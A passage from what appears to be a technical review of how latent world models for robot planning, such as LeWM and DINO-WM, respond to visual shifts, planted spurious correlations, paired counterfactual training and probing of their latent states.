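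They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, and not the size of the error, are the main cause of failure, but the data support a weaker claim. Error and failure both increase with the shift, so they are correlated across levels. The overlap shows only that the error adds little to a prediction of failure once the level of shift is known. One likely reason is that some errors, as in the tray example, don't change the ranking of the candidate plans. Whatever the reason, a higher latent error on a recoloured scene is poor evidence that the robot will fail there.

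### Adding distractor squares

In a separate test, Maes and colleagues placed solid squares at random positions over the image. Success fell roughly with the square of their number, in all the models:

success(k) ≈ s₀ − ck²

Here s₀ is the success rate without squares, k is the number of squares, and c is a constant. The k-th square lowers the success rate by c(2k − 1), so the third lowers it five times as much as the first.

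Success falls little with the first few squares and then drops quickly. This helps to rule out the explanation that a square does harm only by covering the block or pusher, with probability q, and that a single covering ruins the run. In that case, success with k squares would be s₀(1 − q)ᵏ, and each extra square would reduce it by less than the one before. It seems more likely that clutter builds up in the latent state until the planner can no longer rank the plans, although several partial coverings might also add up this way. Similarly, *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes tests in which the latent space of LeWM-type models collapsed under irrelevant visual distractors.

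Because the squares land at random, this is a test of clutter and not of a shortcut.

### The same changes with frozen features

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested a similar set of changes on the same platform in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026) and got much more favourable results for DINO-WM. They compared it with LeWM and with their own model, SlotContrast-WM, which groups the features of a frozen DINOv3 encoder into slots (short vectors that each describe one object) and predicts future slots. All three models were trained on a single rendering of the scene, with a blue pusher, a grey block and a white background. The tests used 50 goals and three random seeds.

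When objects changed colour, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for all three models and hardest for LeWM. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that LeWM summarises the whole image in one vector, so a new background changes the entire vector.

DINO-WM's poor scores in the earlier *stable-worldmodel* table don't really contradict this. That table mostly shows that DINO-WM struggles with random-policy goals, whatever the colours. SlotContrast-WM succeeded in about 85 percent of unshifted Push-T runs, so its goals were evidently the easier, expert ones, and the success rate was high enough for a drop to be visible.

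A starting score can also mislead when success is too easy. On the Cube task, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success under every change. But random actions already succeed there in 48 percent of runs, since only the cube's final position counts, and SlotContrast-WM reaches only about 73. A fairer measure subtracts the random rate r:

share of skill kept = (success after the change − r) / (success before it − r)

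If SlotContrast-WM's success rate fell from 73 to 60 percent, it would keep 82 percent of its success but only 48 percent of its skill. LeWM's success rate fell almost to the random rate when the background colour or camera angle changed, so it lost nearly all of its skill.

### When the object changes shape

Every model that Nazirjonov and colleagues tested failed on Push-T when an object's shape changed. They attribute this to contact, because the same push turns an L-shaped block differently from a T-shaped one. A model that had seen only a T would then predict the wrong movement even if its encoder located the new block perfectly.

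The encoder could also be at fault, since it wasn't trained on an L and may encode its position or angle incorrectly. Changing the shape changes both the image and the physics, so the success rate can't show which one caused the failure. A simulator could separate them by rendering a T that collides like an L, and then an L that collides like a T. If the model failed only on the first, the physics would be responsible. PLDM's result with the new pusher shows that a physical change doesn't always prevent success.

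With more varied training data, researchers could instead test whether a model has learned a general rule for how shape affects movement. *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026) describes PushObj, a version of Push-T with 5,000 training trajectories for each of four shapes, plus three new shapes for testing. A model trained on PushObj has had the chance to learn such a rule, so failure on a new shape would show that it had not done so.

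### Do pretrained features suffice?

Nazirjonov and colleagues think frozen pretrained features are the main reason some models are robust to changes in appearance, since both robust models use them. The comparison is suggestive, but LeWM also differs from DINO-WM in other ways. DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each image patch, so repainting a block directly alters only some of the vectors, whereas LeWM compresses the whole image into 192 numbers. Training LeWM's encoder from scratch with a patch-based latent state would show how much of the difference in robustness comes from pretraining.

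Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in navigation. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, they trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. They then changed each house's appearance but kept the floor plan, object positions and starting points, and checked in the simulator that the same places were still reachable. Some agents used PPO, a standard method that learns actions directly without a world model.

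| Agent | Training house | All appearance changes together |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder learned from scratch | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, encoder learned from scratch | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The three frozen encoders are all pretrained networks of the same general kind, but one did no better than learning from scratch. The difference evidently depends on how the encoder was pretrained and on what data. Even the best agent remained sensitive to new materials on walls, floors and ceilings, which alone lowered its success to 0.89.

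Other studies also disagree. Srivastava and colleagues report that Schneider and colleagues found little benefit from frozen features in model-based reinforcement learning, while Jones and colleagues found a clear benefit under severe visual shifts. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that Schneider's result may differ because the visual factors already varied in training, the simulated scenes looked less like real interiors, or the frozen features passed through only a single linear layer. None of these explanations has been tested.

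*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) reports a worse result for V-JEPA 2, a frozen video encoder. A probe that predicted the robot's action from the encoder's features had an R² of 0.40 on clean images and −4.66 under the worst disturbance. Always guessing the average action would give an R² of zero, so −4.66 means the probe's squared error was more than five times that of guessing the average. *ST-WAM* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a robot model that also predicts DINO features. It had 61.5 percent real-world success under visual shifts, against 25.8 percent for Fast-WAM, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of those features.

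The evidence better supports the view that DINO features help a good deal with changes in appearance but aren't enough alone. DINO-WM also uses them, yet it lost up to 40 percent of its success on the PointMaze backgrounds of Toso and colleagues. The bisimulation encoder they added largely avoided this loss. Performance also depends on what a model builds on the features. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained world models on successive checkpoints of their slot encoder, all using the same frozen DINOv3 features, and found that planning success on Push-T rose with how cleanly the slots separated the objects (a correlation of 0.96).

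The navigation study also shows two limits of changing one factor at a time. First, the separate drops in success don't add up to the drop when all the changes are made together. For TD-MPC2, the separate drops sum to 0.34 and the combined drop is 0.45, while for PPO they sum to 0.94 and the combined drop is 0.64. Second, the amount of change in the image doesn't predict how much success falls. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the image's colours by about one grey level out of 255 and lowered PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58, whereas new lighting shifted them by about five levels and did not lower it.

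### Sensitivity without a shortcut

A drop in success means different things for colour and shape. Repainting the block does not change the right plan, so if the robot then fails, better vision would have prevented the mistake, unless the new colour hides something, such as a blue background behind the blue pusher. A new shape may change the right plan, so a model that plans differently is not necessarily wrong. The shape test therefore fails one condition for a valid shortcut test, that the edit must not alter the physics.

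The colour test does not meet another condition for a shortcut, which is that the cue was correlated with the right answer in training. According to the stable-worldmodel guide, colours and shapes stay at fixed default values unless the experimenter varies them, so the default data contain no link between the block's colour and its movement. Errors on a red block therefore show that the model is sensitive to colour, but they are not enough to show that it learned a shortcut.

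When Maes and colleagues varied the background through the colour wheel, LeWM's success stayed high near white and along the green axis but collapsed towards red, blue and purple. They suggest that the model "latches onto specific background-foreground color contrasts" rather than the geometry of the task, which would be close to a shortcut. Familiarity explains the pattern at least as well, since white and the marker's green filled large areas of the training images.

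One colour cue did carry information in training, though. The pusher was always blue and the block always grey, so an encoder could have learned to locate the pusher by finding the blue region, whose position varied from frame to frame. Repainting the pusher red would break such a rule, but it would also introduce an unfamiliar colour.

Exchanging the two colours would be a better test, because a grey pusher and a blue block use only colours that the model has seen on moving objects. If the encoder identifies the pusher by colour, its estimate of the pusher's position should match the block's position, but if the swap only makes the estimate less accurate, the errors should not consistently point towards the block. Nazirjonov and colleagues already included a blue block among their changes, so an easy first check would be to compare the encoded pusher positions for that block with those for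 a red one.

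## Reversing a planted correlation in simulated pushing

Unlike a test with unfamiliar colours, a reversed-correlation split can show that a world model has learned a shortcut. Resani and Shi built such splits for several simulated systems, most of them pushing tasks. In each system, a cue they call the context correlates with the outcome in training, and this correlation is reversed in the test. The context, such as a pattern in the image border, cannot affect the physics, and all its values are familiar from training.

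Do-JEPA is a method for training world models, but its data can also be used to test a model trained another way.

### Two futures from one saved state

The data come from running a simulator twice. Resani and Shi save its full state, run it forward under an action a, restore the state, and run it again under a reference action a₀, which usually does nothing. The random noise and all later actions are the same in both runs. The encoder turns the two outcomes into latent states, and their difference is the effect of the action:

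Δz = z(a) − z(a₀)

The model's estimate of that effect comes from running the predictor twice from the same starting state:

Δẑ = P(z, a) − P(z, a₀)

Training adds an effect loss, ‖Δẑ − Δz‖², to the usual prediction error. The simulator's state has to be restored exactly. An early version restored the objects' positions but not the record of their contacts, so repeated runs differed by 1.6 units, which would have counted as an effect of the action.

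Sharing the noise makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the outcomes of actions a and b are C + Eₐ and C + E_b, where C is a random disturbance that has nothing to do with the action. If both runs have the same C, it drops out of the difference. If each run draws its own, the variance of the difference grows:

same disturbance: Var(Eₐ − E_b)
separate disturbances: Var(Eₐ − E_b) + 2Var(C)

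Chen, Wang and Li (2026) prove this in *Counterfactual Quotient Models* and test it on four simulated bodies whose observations they mixed with 64 channels of drifting noise. They trained one model on differences between paired runs and another, with the same architecture, on complete futures. Each model then had to choose the best of a few first actions for a goal it had not seen. On Reacher, with five actions, the model trained on differences was right in 95.5 percent of cases and the other in 26.0 percent, while guessing would be right in 20 percent. On Walker, which has more joints and more contact with the ground, the figures were 31.3 and 29.9 percent, so removing the shared noise doesn't help when the model can't represent the action's effect.

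Pairs also contain information that ordinary recordings lack. In *WhatIf*, a proposal without experimental results, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove that logged data determine the average outcome of each action but not its effect in a particular situation. Let U be a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. In one world, both actions lead to the outcome U. In another, the first action leads to U and the second action leads to −U. Recordings from the two worlds look identical because each recording contains only one action. But switching from the first action to the second changes nothing in the first world and changes the outcome by −2U in the second.

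A planner that ranks actions by their average outcome does not need this extra information, but it needs recordings in which the choice of action depended only on information the model also receives. If a human demonstrator pushed harder because a block felt heavy, and nothing in the recording indicates the block's weight, even the model's estimate of the average effect will be wrong.

### Context twins

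A context twin is a second observation of the same physical state with a different context. If g is the function that renders a state s and a context c into an observation, the two observations are

o = g(s, c) and o′ = g(s, c′)

This is a cue swap, so a correct model should predict the same physical effect for both. The context loss penalises any difference:

‖Δẑ(c) − Δẑ(c′)‖²

The unsquared distance, averaged over test examples, measures how much the context influences the predicted effect. Resani and Shi call it the context shift.

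*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) describes a related test that needs no twin. A video world model generates two futures with the same past and the same random noise but different actions. The simulator supplies a mask of the pixels that the change of action can affect. Any difference outside the mask is a mistake by the model, for example a lamp that goes out because the gripper moved left instead of right. So far, Ma and colleagues have shown this only in a small grid world. The test fails when the action moves the camera, because then every pixel may change.

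### A synthetic system with a known answer

The simplest of Resani and Shi's systems has seven slots. Four represent objects in a ring, and three represent nuisance variables that the action cannot affect. An action gives one object an impulse, and the motion passes around the ring over the next two steps. The model receives a contact point and a direction, but isn't told which object is pushed. In training, a hidden variable correlates the nuisance variables with the action at 0.95, and the test set reverses this correlation.

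The model selects which slot the action enters by distributing a total weight of 1 across the slots, and a sparsity term pushes nearly all of that weight onto one. The action's effect can then spread from slot to slot.

| Training | Actions sent to the right slot | Weight on nuisance slots | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | 0% | 1.000 | 0.0087 |
| Sparse mask and effect loss | 0% | 1.000 | 0.0086 |
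| Sparse mask, effect loss and support loss | 99.95% | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| No mask, effect loss | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.0027 |

With sparsity alone, the model sent every action into a nuisance slot. The effect loss did not correct this, because the model could pass the effect on from the wrong slot to the right object and still predict the outcome. The support loss did correct it. It uses the first frame after the action to calculate each slot's share of the immediate change,

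yᵢ = ‖Δzᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ‖Δzⱼ‖²

and trains the mask to match. Resani and Shi also changed a setting that sharpens the mask in that version, so the improvement may not be due to the support loss alone.

They conclude that prediction error does not show where the action enters, since the model with the lowest error has no mask. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because the two faulty models have about two and a half times the error of the corrected one. An experimenter would know from this that something was wrong, but not what. Results from an easier version of the system support the conclusion better. In that version, adding the support loss barely changed the prediction error, from 0.00279 to 0.00276, but reduced the movement wrongly predicted for the nuisance variable about 60-fold.

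A slow camera causes a similar problem. A model can learn which object pushes which from the order in which the objects start to move. But if two steps pass between frames, a chain in which A moves B and B moves C looks the same as A moving both. When Resani and Shi hid more of the intermediate steps between frames, the model's score for recovering these links fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect, while its prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105.

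### Push-T with positions as input

The next system is a version of Push-T that gives the model coordinates instead of images, along with three nuisance variables. In training, these variables have a correlation of 0.95 with the contact geometry of the pusher and block, and the test reverses that correlation. Resani and Shi added noise to the coordinates, including 18 pixels to the block's position. The nuisance variables would be of little use to a model with exact coordinates.

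On the reversed data, the ordinary model's prediction error was 2.9 times its error on data like the training set. The test measures prediction error rather than task completion, so replanning cannot mask reliance on the planted correlation. A second model, which limits how effects pass between slots, forecasts what would happen without the action and then adds the action's effect. Its prediction error rose about as much, to 3.1 times, but its error in the predicted effect of the action rose by only 2 percent. The nuisance variables had evidently distorted the no-action forecast, which is the same for every candidate action. It is unclear how much this would harm a planner, because Min and colleagues showed that such a shared error need not change the ranking of plans.

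Resani and Shi then trained the second model with context twins. Here a twin is cheap to make, because shuffling the nuisance variables between examples is enough. They measured how much of the gap between familiar and reversed data the twins closed:

gap closed = 1 − (reversed − familiar, with twins) / (reversed − familiar, without twins)

They had chosen the weight of the context loss partly by looking at the reversed data for one of the three training runs, so only the other two are a fair test. The table scales each run's errors so that its original error on familiar data is 1.

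| Training run | Familiar, no twins | Reversed, no twins | Familiar, twins | Reversed, twins | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 72% |
| Third | 1.00 | 2.95 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 85% |

An earlier run with a context loss 20 times as strong closed 97 percent of the gap and raised the error on familiar data by 19 percent. Almost entirely ignoring the nuisance variables therefore raises the error by at most about a fifth while the correlation holds, whereas relying on them roughly triples the error once the correlation reverses. An ordinary test set would show only the small benefit of relying on them, because the correlation still holds there.

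### CausalWorld, from pixels

In CausalWorld, a simulated robot with three fingers pushes a block, and the model's only inputs are small images and the joint commands. Runs come in pairs, and the reference run starts with a mirrored version of the other run's first command. In training, a visual context has a correlation of about 0.9 with the action's effect.

Resani and Shi tested paired training against a control that used the same images as separate examples, without comparing them. Without this control, any improvement could come just from seeing twice as many outcomes. The table shows how paired training changed each measure relative to the control, averaged over three independently generated versions of the benchmark. Effect error covers only responsive pairs, in which the block's movement differed by at least 2 mm between the two runs.

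| Test split | Context's link to the effect | Physics | Effect error | Context shift | Ordinary prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Reversed | As in training | −3.9% | −66.2% | +52.8% |
| Mechanism | None | Heavier blocks, new friction | −20.3% | −65.4% | +51.5% |
| Composed | Reversed | Heavier blocks, new friction | −19.5% | −66.2% | +51.1% |

Paired training cut the context's influence on predicted effects by about two thirds without any context loss. This is plausible because the subtraction cancels much of the context, so the predicted effects should depend less on it.

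However, the forecast of the block's movement improved by only 3.9 percent in the first row, which is the cleanest reversed-correlation split. The context shift is a distance in each model's own latent space and is not scaled by the size of the predicted effects. A model could therefore lower it by predicting smaller latent effects, or by ignoring context in directions that have little to do with the block. The 66 percent reduction shows that the latent effects depend less on the context, but not that the model lost a harmful shortcut of that size.

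The large rise in ordinary error comes from training the model from scratch with the effect loss. Resani and Shi found they could reduce it either by lowering the weight of the effect loss to a quarter or by taking a fully trained control model and training it briefly with the effect loss added.

| Training with the effect loss | Ordinary prediction error | Effect error under new physics | Context shift |
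|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, full weight | +52% | −20% | −66% |
| From scratch, quarter weight | +10% | −13% | −34% |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | −4% to +2% | −13% | −26% |

Fine-tuning avoids the performance penalty but loses more than half of the reduction in context shift. The penalty for training from scratch also varies. In three further training runs on one version of the benchmark, it was 15 to 18 percent, still above the 10 percent limit that Resani and Shi had set in advance.

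Counting responsive pairs separately serves the same purpose as worst-group accuracy for classifiers. Resani and Shi also fine-tuned LeWM on Push-T pairs and tested it on 5,000 new pairs, of which only 323 were responsive. Paired training lowered the overall effect error by 11.2 percent, mostly because the model predicted more accurately that nothing would happen. On the 323 responsive pairs, its predictions of the block's movement were about 3 percent less accurate. The training actions had been chosen to touch the block half the time. When the model was trained on natural sequences of expert actions instead, its error on the same 323 pairs was about 5.5 percent lower than the control's, so the choice of actions in the pairs can reverse the result.

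### A label that leaked through sampling

The first version of the CausalWorld benchmark had a shortcut of its own. One measure tests whether a model can tell which actions will move the block. To get enough examples of each kind, the data-collection program searched for responsive and non-responsive pairs separately and rejected candidates that did not fit, which left the two groups with different starting positions. A classifier given only each example's setup variables, not the outcome, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.834.

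A finger that starts closer to the block is more likely to move it, so distance is a legitimate predictor of the outcome. But a model could score well using distance alone, without computing the effect of the particular action.

Resani and Shi stopped treating the results from that version as evidence and rebuilt the benchmark. The new program first picks the starting position and action, then runs both branches, then labels the pair by its outcome. It matches the two groups on distance to within a millimetre, drawing on a pool 12 times as large as needed, and assigns the visual context last. The same classifier then scored 0.50, which is chance. This check covers only the variables the classifier receives, so a leak through some other variable could remain.

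Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend a similar check for benchmarks that ask questions about images. They train a language model on most of a benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and test it on the rest. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which generates its questions from templates, and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench. Among CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, for instance, 64 offered a book as an answer, and the book was correct in 60 of them.

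Like hypothesis-only baselines, these checks examine the data set rather than a particular model, so an experimenter can run them with little compute before training a world model.

### Two directions that matter

The context loss worked well on Push-T coordinates, where every number has a physical meaning, but it had a drawback on latent states learned from CausalWorld images. Adding it to paired training there lowered the context shift by another 46 to 47 percent, but raised ordinary error by about a third and effect error by 7 to 15 percent.

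To find out why, Resani and Shi fitted a linear decoder W that turns latent states into physical quantities, and compared two errors:

latent error = ‖Δẑ − Δz‖²
decoded error = ‖W(Δẑ − Δz)‖²

Two directions in the 192-dimensional latent space accounted for about 99.8 percent of the decoded error. The context loss treats all directions alike. A variant that acts only on the predictor left 10 to 19 percent more error in those two directions.

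The uniform measure can be misleading. Suppose a change of context shifts the predicted effect by 1 in each of the 192 directions, for a total squared shift of 192. A penalty that removes the shift from 190 of them reduces the total to 2, a 99 percent reduction. But if the remaining two directions encode the block's movement, the context still changes the predicted movement as much as before.

An experimenter should therefore decode the context shift into millimetres or pixels before drawing conclusions from it. Decoding requires the objects' true positions, which a simulator can provide.

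### Hiding an object or changing the action

Resani and Shi present their method as an alternative to object masking. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes C-JEPA, a world model that represents a scene as object slots. Training hides some objects in every frame of the recent past except the first. The predictor must reconstruct them from the other objects and the actions, and also forecast the future. Copying an object's last known position doesn't work, so the predictor has to learn how objects affect each other.

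The main advantage of masking is that it needs only recorded data. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, masking raised accuracy from 47.7 to 68.8 percent on counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if one object were absent. On Push-T, it raised planning success from 76.0 to 88.7 percent. DINO-WM reached 91.3 percent in the same comparison, but used about 100 times as many numbers to represent each image and took more than eight times as long to plan.

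Masking does not break a spurious correlation, though, and could even strengthen a model's reliance on one. Suppose the position of a hidden block, x, has a correlation of 0.95 with a background cue, c, and both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the cue is the only information available, the best linear estimate of the position is 0.95c, and its mean squared error is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

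Always guessing the average gives an error of 1, so the training loss strongly favours using the cue. If the correlation reverses, the error of the same estimate becomes

1 + 3 × 0.95² ≈ 3.71

which is far worse than ignoring the cue. Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor must use whatever is informative about the hidden object to reach the lowest loss, and they acknowledge that this may include variables linked to it only through a hidden common cause. By "causal" they mean predictive links that stay stable under masking, and they do not claim to identify true causes.

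Some of masking's benefit may come from a shortcut. Nazirjonov and colleagues found that masking helped on Push-T only when the encoder separated objects poorly and the model received proprioception, the robot's reading of its position. In that case, masking raised success from 73.3 to 85.3 percent. Without proprioception, it lowered success with both encoders they tried. They suspect the model reconstructed hidden objects from the robot's position instead of from visible interactions. With a better encoder, their SlotContrast-WM did about as well without masking or proprioception.

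Resani and Shi compared the two approaches directly on images of Push-T. They added a border pattern that had a correlation of 0.95 with the contact geometry in training, and reversed that correlation in the test. All the models used C-JEPA's frozen slots. The table also includes a control that received the paired runs and context twins as ordinary training examples.

| Training | Error in block's position | Effect error, responsive pairs | Context shift, decoded |
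|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 39.0 px | 20.3 px | 19.9 px |
| Paired runs and twins as ordinary examples | 24.9 px | 16.8 px | 12.6 px |
| Do-JEPA | 27.2 px | 17.9 px | 13.7 px |

Do-JEPA beat masking on all of these measures, but the control beat it by a wider margin. Most of the advantage over masking therefore came from the additional data and not from comparing the two futures. In a single training run, the control's position error was 33.2 pixels with the paired runs alone and 24.3 with the twins added. Showing the model the same physical state with different borders, a form of domain randomisation, evidently accounted for much of the improvement. Do-JEPA would have looked better than the control on the latent measure alone, because its context shift was 20 percent lower than the control's before decoding but 9 percent higher after it.

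### What paired training needs, and what it does for planning

Paired runs require a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. On a physical robot, two attempts never start from exactly the same state or meet the same disturbances, so the difference between them is noisy and may be biased. Context twins require the experimenter to know the nuisance in advance and be able to change it without changing the physics. All the nuisances in these experiments were synthetic patterns or variables that Resani and Shi had added.

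Better prediction of effects did not improve planning. Fine-tuning all of LeWM with the effect loss reduced effect error by 29 percent relative to a control fine-tuned on the same images without that loss, but success on Push-T dropped from 94 to 54 percent. The control dropped to 58 percent, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. Freezing the encoder did not prevent it, which suggests that the drop came from fine-tuning the predictor.

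They got round this by leaving the original predictor untouched and adding a small trainable correction:

P′(z, a) = P(z, a) + G(h(z, a)) − G(h(z, a₀))

Here h is an internal layer of the predictor and G is a linear map. The two correction terms cancel for the reference action, so the forecast for when the robot does nothing cannot change. Training also penalised any drift from the original model's forecasts over five steps. In 600 test episodes, the corrected planner succeeded in 87.7 percent and the original in 87.8 percent, and a statistical test put the true difference within 3 percentage points. The correction had lowered effect error by only about 2.5 percent on natural action sequences, so the planner had little to gain.

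## Looking inside the latent state with probes, swaps and rollouts

Resani and Shi's planner shows that a model can predict the effects of actions better without succeeding more often. Finding out why requires looking at the latent state. A probe tests whether the latent state contains a given quantity, a swap measures how far changing that quantity moves the latent state, and a rollout tests whether the predictor predicts that quantity correctly over many steps.

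### A needed feature that the encoder dropped

The tests so far check for features that a model uses but should not, but a model can also lack a feature that the controller needs. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a small synthetic case of this. Each 12-by-12-pixel image has a patch in one corner that takes one of two values at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch. The rest of the image is a moving wave pattern that follows a fixed rule. A robot would face something similar if a signal lamp changed at random and showed which of two bins to use.

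Pendharkar trained the same encoder with several objectives, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to read the patch from the latent state. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| Training objective | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict the next latent state | 0.51 |
| Predict the next latent state, given the action | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 0.52 |
| Predict the next latent state, with reward labels | 1.00 |
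| Reconstruct the image | 1.00 |

The latent states had not collapsed, since they still varied in about 40 independent directions. The latent state was not too small either, since enlarging it from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the plain predictive model's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. Reconstruction keeps everything, so it preserved the patch even when the patch had no effect on the reward. Training with reward labels preserved the patch only when it affected the reward.

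The probe needed labels on only a small share of the training steps. It reached 0.72 with labels on 1 percent of steps, 0.77 with 2 percent, and 1.00 with 5 percent. Pendharkar counts 0.75 as success, so 2 percent barely passes and 5 percent is safer.

The proposed explanation is that encoding a coin flip can't help a model predict the next one. In a second synthetic environment, the plain predictive model encoded the patch perfectly when its value never changed. But unpredictability may not fully explain the failures, because the model that received the action also failed to encode a patch that the action controlled (0.51), even though its predictor had the information to forecast it. The wave pattern probably had enough predictable detail for the model to reach a low training loss without encoding the patch, much as fixed backgrounds did in the moving-dot videos of Sobal and colleagues.

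Training with inverse dynamics kept the patch in the latent state when the training actions mostly matched it. Demonstrations by someone who reacts to the signal lamp might therefore keep the lamp in the latent state, while random exploration would not. Pendharkar does not claim that large pretrained models have this fault, and nobody has measured how often it occurs in real robot data.

### Why removing a cue misses the fault

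Let o and o′ show the same scene with the two values of the patch. If the encoder has dropped the patch, then

E(o) = E(o′)

and every forecast, cost and action that follows is the same for both images. The measured effect of the patch is zero. For a spurious background, zero is a pass. Here it is the fault, and the number alone can't tell the two cases apart. The experimenter has to know beforehand that the right action depends on the patch. Removing other cues doesn't help either, because the model's output contains no trace of the patch that could lead anyone to it. A probe does reveal the loss, but only if someone thinks to train one for that feature.

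Image classifiers are less prone to this problem, because any feature that predicts the label also lowers the training loss. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that classifiers misled by backgrounds often still encode the object well. Retraining only the last layer, on a small data set without the spurious link, recovered much of the lost worst-group accuracy. This repair works only if the encoder still captures the feature. Pendharkar estimated that the predictive model's latent state held zero information about the patch, so a new last layer could not have recovered it. Repairing that model requires changing the encoder, as the reward labels did.

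### Readable but too faint to matter

LeWM encodes the quantities that matter in Push-T. When Maes and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on its latent states, the predicted and true values had a correlation of 0.998 for the pusher's position, 0.999 for the block's position and 0.990 for the block's angle. A good probe score doesn't show that the block influences planning, because a probe can amplify a signal that hardly affects the planning cost.

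Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove this with a construction that is easy to follow in numbers. Suppose 186 of the 192 latent numbers have nothing to do with the task and a variance of 1. The other six hold the poses of the pusher and block, scaled down to a tenth of that spread. A linear probe multiplies those six by ten and reads them perfectly. The expected squared distance between two random scenes is

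2 × 186 + 2 × 6 × 0.1² = 372.12

and the six useful numbers contribute 0.12 of it, about 0.03 percent. A planner that minimises this distance would almost ignore the block.

To see whether real models have this problem, Hu and colleagues took random pairs of images and ranked them twice, by latent distance and by how much the positions and angles differed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. On Push-T, the correlation was 0.70 for DINO-WM and 0.13 for LeWM. They concluded that information about the task can be easy to read from a latent state while "barely influencing latent distance".

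### Swapping the block and the pusher

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, directly measured how much each object influences LeWM's latent state. They re-rendered 4,000 Push-T scenes with one variable changed and encoded the results with LeWM. Moving the block by one pixel moved the latent state by 0.82 on average, and moving the pusher by one pixel moved it by 0.28. The typical distance between the latent states of unrelated scenes was 19.7.

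They also copied single variables from one scene into another and compared the resulting shift with the distance between the two original scenes:

share = mean ‖E(first scene after the swap) − E(first scene)‖² / mean ‖E(second scene) − E(first scene)‖²

| Copied from the second scene | Share of the squared latent distance |
|---|---|
| Block position and angle | 99% |
| Block position only | 90% |
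| Block angle only | 61% |
| Pusher position | 44% |

The block clearly influences the latent state more than the pusher does, but the two percentages are not parts of a whole. If the latent state stored the block and the pusher in separate numbers, the percentages would add up to 100, but they add up to 143. After the block swap, the new scene still differs from the second one in the pusher's position, which alone shifts the latent state by 44 percent. The block swap moves the latent state about as far as the second scene is from the first, but to a different point.

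### The dispute over the 0.13 correlation

Bhosikar and colleagues attribute the low correlation to saturation, which would explain how it can be only 0.13 when the block accounts for 99 percent of the distance. They repeated the correlation test and got a similar figure, 0.16. Moving the block by 16 pixels shifts the latent state by 59 percent of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels shifts it by 88 percent. Larger moves add little, so the encoder places a block 50 pixels away and one 90 pixels away at nearly the same distance. Most random pairs are in this range, where latent distance barely changes as the block moves farther.

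| Pairs of scenes | Median distance between the blocks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 pixels | 0.16 |
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 0.41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 0.11 |

Restricting a sample to a narrow range usually lowers a correlation. Here the correlation is higher among the closest pairs, which is good evidence for saturation. Both groups' measurements can therefore be right. LeWM's latent distance is a poor measure of how far apart two random scenes are, even though the block strongly influences it. If a planner uses this distance as its cost function, the function guides the block well near the goal but is almost flat far from it.

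Whether the flat range hurts depends on the task. Hu and colleagues propose SCALE, a version of LeWM with an extra training loss of 1 minus the correlation between latent and physical distances. They compare it with a control that learns to predict the same physical variables from the latent state, which makes the variables easier to decode but doesn't adjust the latent distances. The success rates below are averages over five planning budgets, ranging from 30 to 9,000 simulated action sequences per plan, so they are lower than LeWM's usual scores.

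| Model | Push-T: correlation | Push-T: success | TwoRoom: correlation | TwoRoom: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.13 | 63.9% | 0.41 | 82.5% |
| LeWM with state prediction | 0.18 | 69.1% | 0.41 | 83.3% |
| SCALE | 0.77 | 68.3% | 0.77 | 92.7% |
| DINO-WM | 0.70 | 51.7% | 0.85 | 98.2% |

In TwoRoom, success rises with the correlation. On Push-T, the control has a correlation of only 0.18 but does at least as well as SCALE, and DINO-WM does worst of all. This may be because navigation depends more on ranking long distances correctly, while block pushing depends more on precision near the goal. DINO-WM's predictor is probably also a reason, since its forecasts on Push-T had about eight times LeWM's error, relative to the spread of each model's latent states. The correlation is computed from real images, so it doesn't reflect forecast errors.

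The correlation also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the physical state. *SWIM* (2026) points out that SCALE weights all the supplied variables equally, so irrelevant ones can shape the latent space. That risk looks small in these tasks: when Hu and colleagues added velocities and redundant variables, average success changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and by 2.6 in the other.

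### An accidental background swap

A swap test requires the re-rendered image to differ from the original only in the chosen variable. Bhosikar and colleagues checked this by re-rendering scenes with nothing changed. On Push-T, the squared latent distance between the original and its copy was 0.34, compared with 278 for a block moved by about 17 pixels.

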